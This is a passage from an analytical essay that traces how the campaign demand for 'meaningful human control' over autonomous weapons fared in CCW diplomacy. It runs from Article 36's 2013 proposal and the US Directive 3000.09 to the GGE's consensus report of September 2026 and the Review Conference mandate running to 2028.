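Existing practice can help identify unrealistic standards, but it cannot show that current weapons are under sufficient control. Article 36 (2014) complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published information on which civilian objects might match the target profiles of sensor-fused weapons. It also noted that, although Britain's Brimstone missile could search for armoured vehicles by itself, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor each engagement until impact.

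Article 36 answered the charge of vagueness by saying that the phrase was meant to start a negotiation about its content. In his 2016 paper, Moyes wrote that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states had worked out what they required. He suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because it had not come from a government. At the CCW in November 2015, Article 36 (2015) had also extended its demand on Britain to other governments. It said that those that called the concept vague but promised human control over their own weapons should explain how they ensured it.

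That is a good reply to a government that has made such a promise. UNIDIR added that treaties in this field already contain undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". But an undefined term helps only if states are willing to work out what it means, and it lets unwilling states keep discussing the word. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, complained that after a dozen years of talks some people still thought meaningful control required a hand on the trigger, while others thought an engineer could exercise some control by writing the targeting code. He proposed "mindful" control instead, meaning that the user must be attentive and actually deliberate. This would rule out a supervisor who has an off switch but never thinks of using it, but states would have to agree on how to recognise a mindful operator.

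### Control or judgement?

The United States had its own wording before Article 36 published its paper. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued on 21 November 2012, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American delegates referred to this wording at the CCW meetings of 2014 and 2015, and the department kept it when reissuing the directive in January 2023.

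"Control" suggests that a person can direct or stop the weapon, perhaps even after launch. A commander can complete a judgement before launch, by considering the target area, the weapon and the likely harm and deciding to go ahead, so a missile that nobody can recall can still meet a standard of judgement. "Meaningful" also suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, whereas an "appropriate" level may be very low for some tasks. The United States defended this flexibility in a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The United States argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, that computers might perform some functions better than people, and that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real challenges.

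Roff came to believe that the two sides were saying much the same thing. In a December 2016 paper for CCW delegates, which she summarised in her later account, she pointed out that the Pentagon's own legal manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons, just as Article 36 did. She also maintained that meaningful human control had always referred to the processes and rules by which humans govern the use of force, not to physical control over a weapon. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch likewise saw a basic consensus behind the words "control", "judgment" and "intervention", according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*.

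They were right that nobody in this dispute wanted to hand legal responsibility to a machine, but the disagreement was about more than vocabulary. Article 36 wanted a legal minimum for every attack, while the directive is a national policy that lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is appropriate. Article 36 could have replaced "meaningful" with the American "appropriate" and kept most of its proposal, but it would have lost much more by giving up "over individual attacks".

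Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2019) proposed "if-then" rules that would let the level of human control vary without leaving the choice to each army. The "if" part would describe the circumstances, including where a weapon will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part would set the kind of control the law requires for each use. They adapted a five-level scale from Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a human selects the target and initiates the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets for a human to choose from, and at the third, it selects a target that a human must approve. At the fourth and fifth levels, the program selects and engages targets itself, but only at the fourth does a human supervise and have the power to abort the attack.

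Such rules might allow a ship's missile defence to operate at the fourth level at sea and require a higher level for strikes in a city. This meets the American objection to a single standard. They would not be easy to negotiate, because states would have to agree on a list of situations as well as a principle. The scale also classifies what the human and the program each do, with little regard to how well the human understands the situation. An operator who approves every target a program selects would satisfy the third level, even if they only press a button whenever a light comes on.

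### The guiding principles of 2019

The CCW's 2016 Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, as Diva International's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) reported. Human control remained a central subject. Amoroso and Tamburrini observed in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that most delegations stressed its importance, including many that did not endorse a requirement for *meaningful* human control.

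In August 2018 the group adopted a list of possible guiding principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law (ESIL), international consensus went no further than this. Even supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about what it should require. In March 2019 Article 36 (2019) was still pressing the group on the difference between "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, and "control in use".

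The CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles in November 2019. They kept the principle of human responsibility and added one on "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The principles needed consensus, and the United States opposed a standard of control, so they were unlikely to include Article 36's phrase. "Interaction" is a much weaker standard than "control", since even the person at the fire button interacts with a machine. The requirement to comply with the law gives the principle some force, but governments that considered existing law sufficient could accept it without changing their policies.

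## How much of the idea survives in the draft rules of 2026?

In November 2023, four years after adopting the guiding principles, the CCW's members told the GGE to start drafting. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that calls for "control and human judgement" over autonomous weapons. Campaigners had originally wanted "meaningful human control", and until that summer the draft had referred to "human judgement and control". In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference gave the group until 2028 to turn the text into an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

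### The rolling text

The 2023 mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) record, required the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments could therefore work on the content without first deciding whether it would become a treaty. This made it easier for opponents of a treaty to take part, but it also meant that agreeing on a clause did not make it law.

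In 2024 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a draft that became known as the rolling text, and he kept revising it in response to delegations' comments. Under the 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL.

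That wording combined "control", the word Article 36 and its allies had campaigned for, with "judgement", which the United States had preferred since 2012. "Context-appropriate" allowed the human role to vary with the situation. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 42 states ready to negotiate from the rolling text, noted "growing convergence" around the concept. Delegates at the same session were still debating what the concept meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

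The rolling text also settled, at least provisionally and in Article 36's favour, the NGO's old disagreement with Alistair Burt over setting parameters. The text defines a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention as autonomous, even if a human operator set the target parameters. A state that had set them would still have to ensure human judgement and control.

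The December text listed five measures for doing so. Robert in den Bosch carried four of them into paragraph 36(a)–(d) of a draft final report in July 2026. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarises the draft.

| Article 36, 2013 | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 |
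|---|---|---|
| Information about the target, context and effects | A human assesses legal obligations; those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects | A human can assess legal compliance and ethical considerations (a); limits on scale, type of target, time and space (b) |
| Action: a human initiates each attack | No equivalent, but limits on the number of engagements, human intervention before significant changes to the mission, and a means of deactivation | No equivalent, but limits on the number of engagements (b), only a human can change target and mission parameters (c), and a means of deactivation (d) |
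| Accountability for outcomes | Responsible chain of command; separate clauses on individual accountability | Responsible chain of command (a); separate measures on accountability |

The drafts come closest to the 2013 paper on the information a commander needs. A commander who has to limit the area, the duration and the types of target must know something about all three, and these are largely the limits that Article 36 found missing from the British doctrine note. But neither draft requires a person to initiate each attack. The nearest substitute is the limit on the number of engagements. If a commander sets it at one, the weapon has to stop after each engagement until somebody authorises another, but if the limit is twenty, it could carry out twenty attacks that nobody has considered separately.

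The measure that in den Bosch left out in July would have confined weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC wanted a rule restricting them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that other objects may be military targets only temporarily. For example, an army might use a civilian bus to carry soldiers, then return it to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but neither draft contained one.

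### Why the word order matters

By the time the group met for its last session, on 31 August 2026, the chair's proposal no longer included the term "context-appropriate" and instead listed factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the removal of the idea of an "appropriate level" of control, arguing that the level should always be sufficient and only the measures should vary.

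The dispute on 1 September was about another change, In den Bosch's rewording of "human judgement and control" as "control and human judgement". "Human" had described both nouns but now described only "judgement", so the control could come from something other than a person. He explained that several delegations found "human" unclear when placed directly before "control", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bonnie Docherty's written statement for Human Rights Watch that day matches the transcript on the wording, since she urged the group to link "human" to both words.

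To balance the change, in den Bosch proposed adding a sentence saying that humans would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that the weapon's use would comply with IHL.

The United States welcomed the new word order, under which the control did not have to be human. Its delegate said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that armed forces had built automated measures of control into weapons for decades. Britain also preferred the new phrase, although Lord Astor had promised human control thirteen years earlier. It argued that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that may be necessary, and that maintaining human judgement was critical. Japan also supported the change, as did Israel, which feared that readers would take the old phrase to require ongoing human control over a weapon's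 operation.

Norway and Pakistan objected, according to the UN transcript of the afternoon meeting. Norway considered "human judgement and control" already a major concession, and worried that the human role would shrink as people delegated more tasks to machines. Pakistan pointed out that people take all the control measures: they set the target profile, limit the area and duration, and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. It warned that if the text attached "human" only to "judgement", someone could conclude that "a machine could control itself".

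For a munition with a self-destruct timer, this is mostly a dispute about labels, because a person set the timer. It matters more for a weapon in which a second program checks the targeting software and calls off doubtful strikes. A state could describe that program as the control and the decision to launch as the human judgement, and claim to satisfy both halves of the phrase. The chair's additional sentence made that claim harder to defend by stating that human beings exercise the control. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because of that sentence.

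Norway was also prepared to accept the new order, but not the proviso about determining compliance, which it read as suggesting that one determination before activation is enough. Suppose a commander finds a road clear of civilians at noon and sends a weapon to patrol it, and refugees arrive at two. The commander may have judged the situation in good faith but, as Norway pointed out, article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, and therefore reassessment as circumstances change.

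Ireland proposed that people should remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore thought this impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human operator could not meaningfully intervene. Norway replied that the proposal did not demand constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply the outcome of that judgement to the weapon at that point.

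Norway's answer is persuasive and close to the "timely consideration" that Article 36 asked for in 2013. A ship's crew cannot assess every incoming missile, but they can switch off the automatic defence when an airliner approaches. The United States and Israel raised the opposite objection to the proviso, denying that existing law requires a specific human determination of compliance. The American delegate added that such a determination is not always possible in practice.

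This reflected a disagreement about what the law already requires. Türkiye argued that human control over the use of force is not a rule of customary law, because state practice is still forming and states do not yet share a belief that they are legally obliged to ensure it. The United States likewise held that control and human judgement help states implement the rules on attacks but are not legal standards themselves. The ICRC accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but argued that existing rules do require humans to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. If the ICRC is right, much of what Article 36 wanted is already law, and a treaty would mainly make it explicit.

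### What the chair cut

In den Bosch's proposal also dropped the limit on the number of engagements. He argued that states had not reached consensus on it and the text already limited the scale of the operation. Türkiye supported the change, arguing that a number fixed in advance makes little sense when several platforms attack together. Norway, Nigeria, the ICRC and others asked him to restore the limit. Stop Killer Robots said that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

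A limit on scale could also restrict the number of attacks, but only if states interpret it that way. A weapon confined to a small area for one hour may still attack many times. The cut removed the measure closest to Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks, so it may matter more in practice than the order of the words.

On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch removed another clause, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss.

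Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* noted that in early 2026 some participants complained that earlier language on predictability and traceability was missing from the rolling text. By July the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Commanders need a predictable weapon to judge its likely effects, and investigators need a traceable one to find out why it struck a school, for example. But some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL. On 3 September in den Bosch said that he had kept the paragraph and clarified the terms. His summary of the adopted report the following week did not mention predictability or traceability, and referred instead to a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood".

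### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. Aurel Sari quotes its definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026): an autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

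Sari regards the definition as a mixed success. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target and another confirm it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon system, which makes it harder to say what humans are supposed to control.

The definition preserves something of Article 36's idea of an individual attack. A weapon falls outside it if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway's example during the negotiations, a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a road, resembles Article 36's own convoy example. Three combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not count as one group. But the report uses the distinction to help decide which weapons count as autonomous, while Article 36 had used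 it to decide what an autonomous weapon may do.

Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. In its view, the references did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and a weapon could still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

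Campaigners could accept part of this. Stop Killer Robots had told the group on 1 September that the concept did not mean constant direct control, and Article 36 had never asked for such control. But campaigners disagreed with Türkiye about whether the human role should be a legal requirement.

### Did the substance survive?

Stop Killer Robots mostly judged the drafts by their content. On 1 September it described the measures in paragraph 36 as key aspects of what it would call meaningful human control, or "whatever formulation states settle on". Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) had welcomed provisions to help users understand their weapons for the same reason in March. After the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation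 for negotiations.

Others stressed what the text had lost. Morales's *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026) ran under a headline saying that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. It still called the common understanding on core elements "no minor feat".

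There is a good case that the idea survives in what it asks about information, since by 2026 more than a hundred states were negotiating over limits on time, place and target type. What it asks about human action seems more diluted, because neither the December nor the July text required a human to initiate each attack, and the chair then proposed removing the limit on engagements as well.

Whether a government uses the term "human control" is a poor guide to its position. At the same preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but it wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States resisted the term but was willing to discuss specific measures in detail.

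### The Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Britain welcomed the report and hoped for a mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible for the subject, called the group's work a solid foundation.

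Support for negotiations had grown since the joint statement of 2025. By 4 September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

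The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections to a treaty mandate. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, named the United States and Russia among the countries that had the technology and were reluctant to accept binding rules.

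States agreed on a mandate for the GGE "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, with work continuing until 2028. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the *elements* of an instrument. States left the instrument's legal status open, and the group is to recommend one, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Because the group works by consensus, Russia or any other party can still block a recommendation to make the instrument binding.
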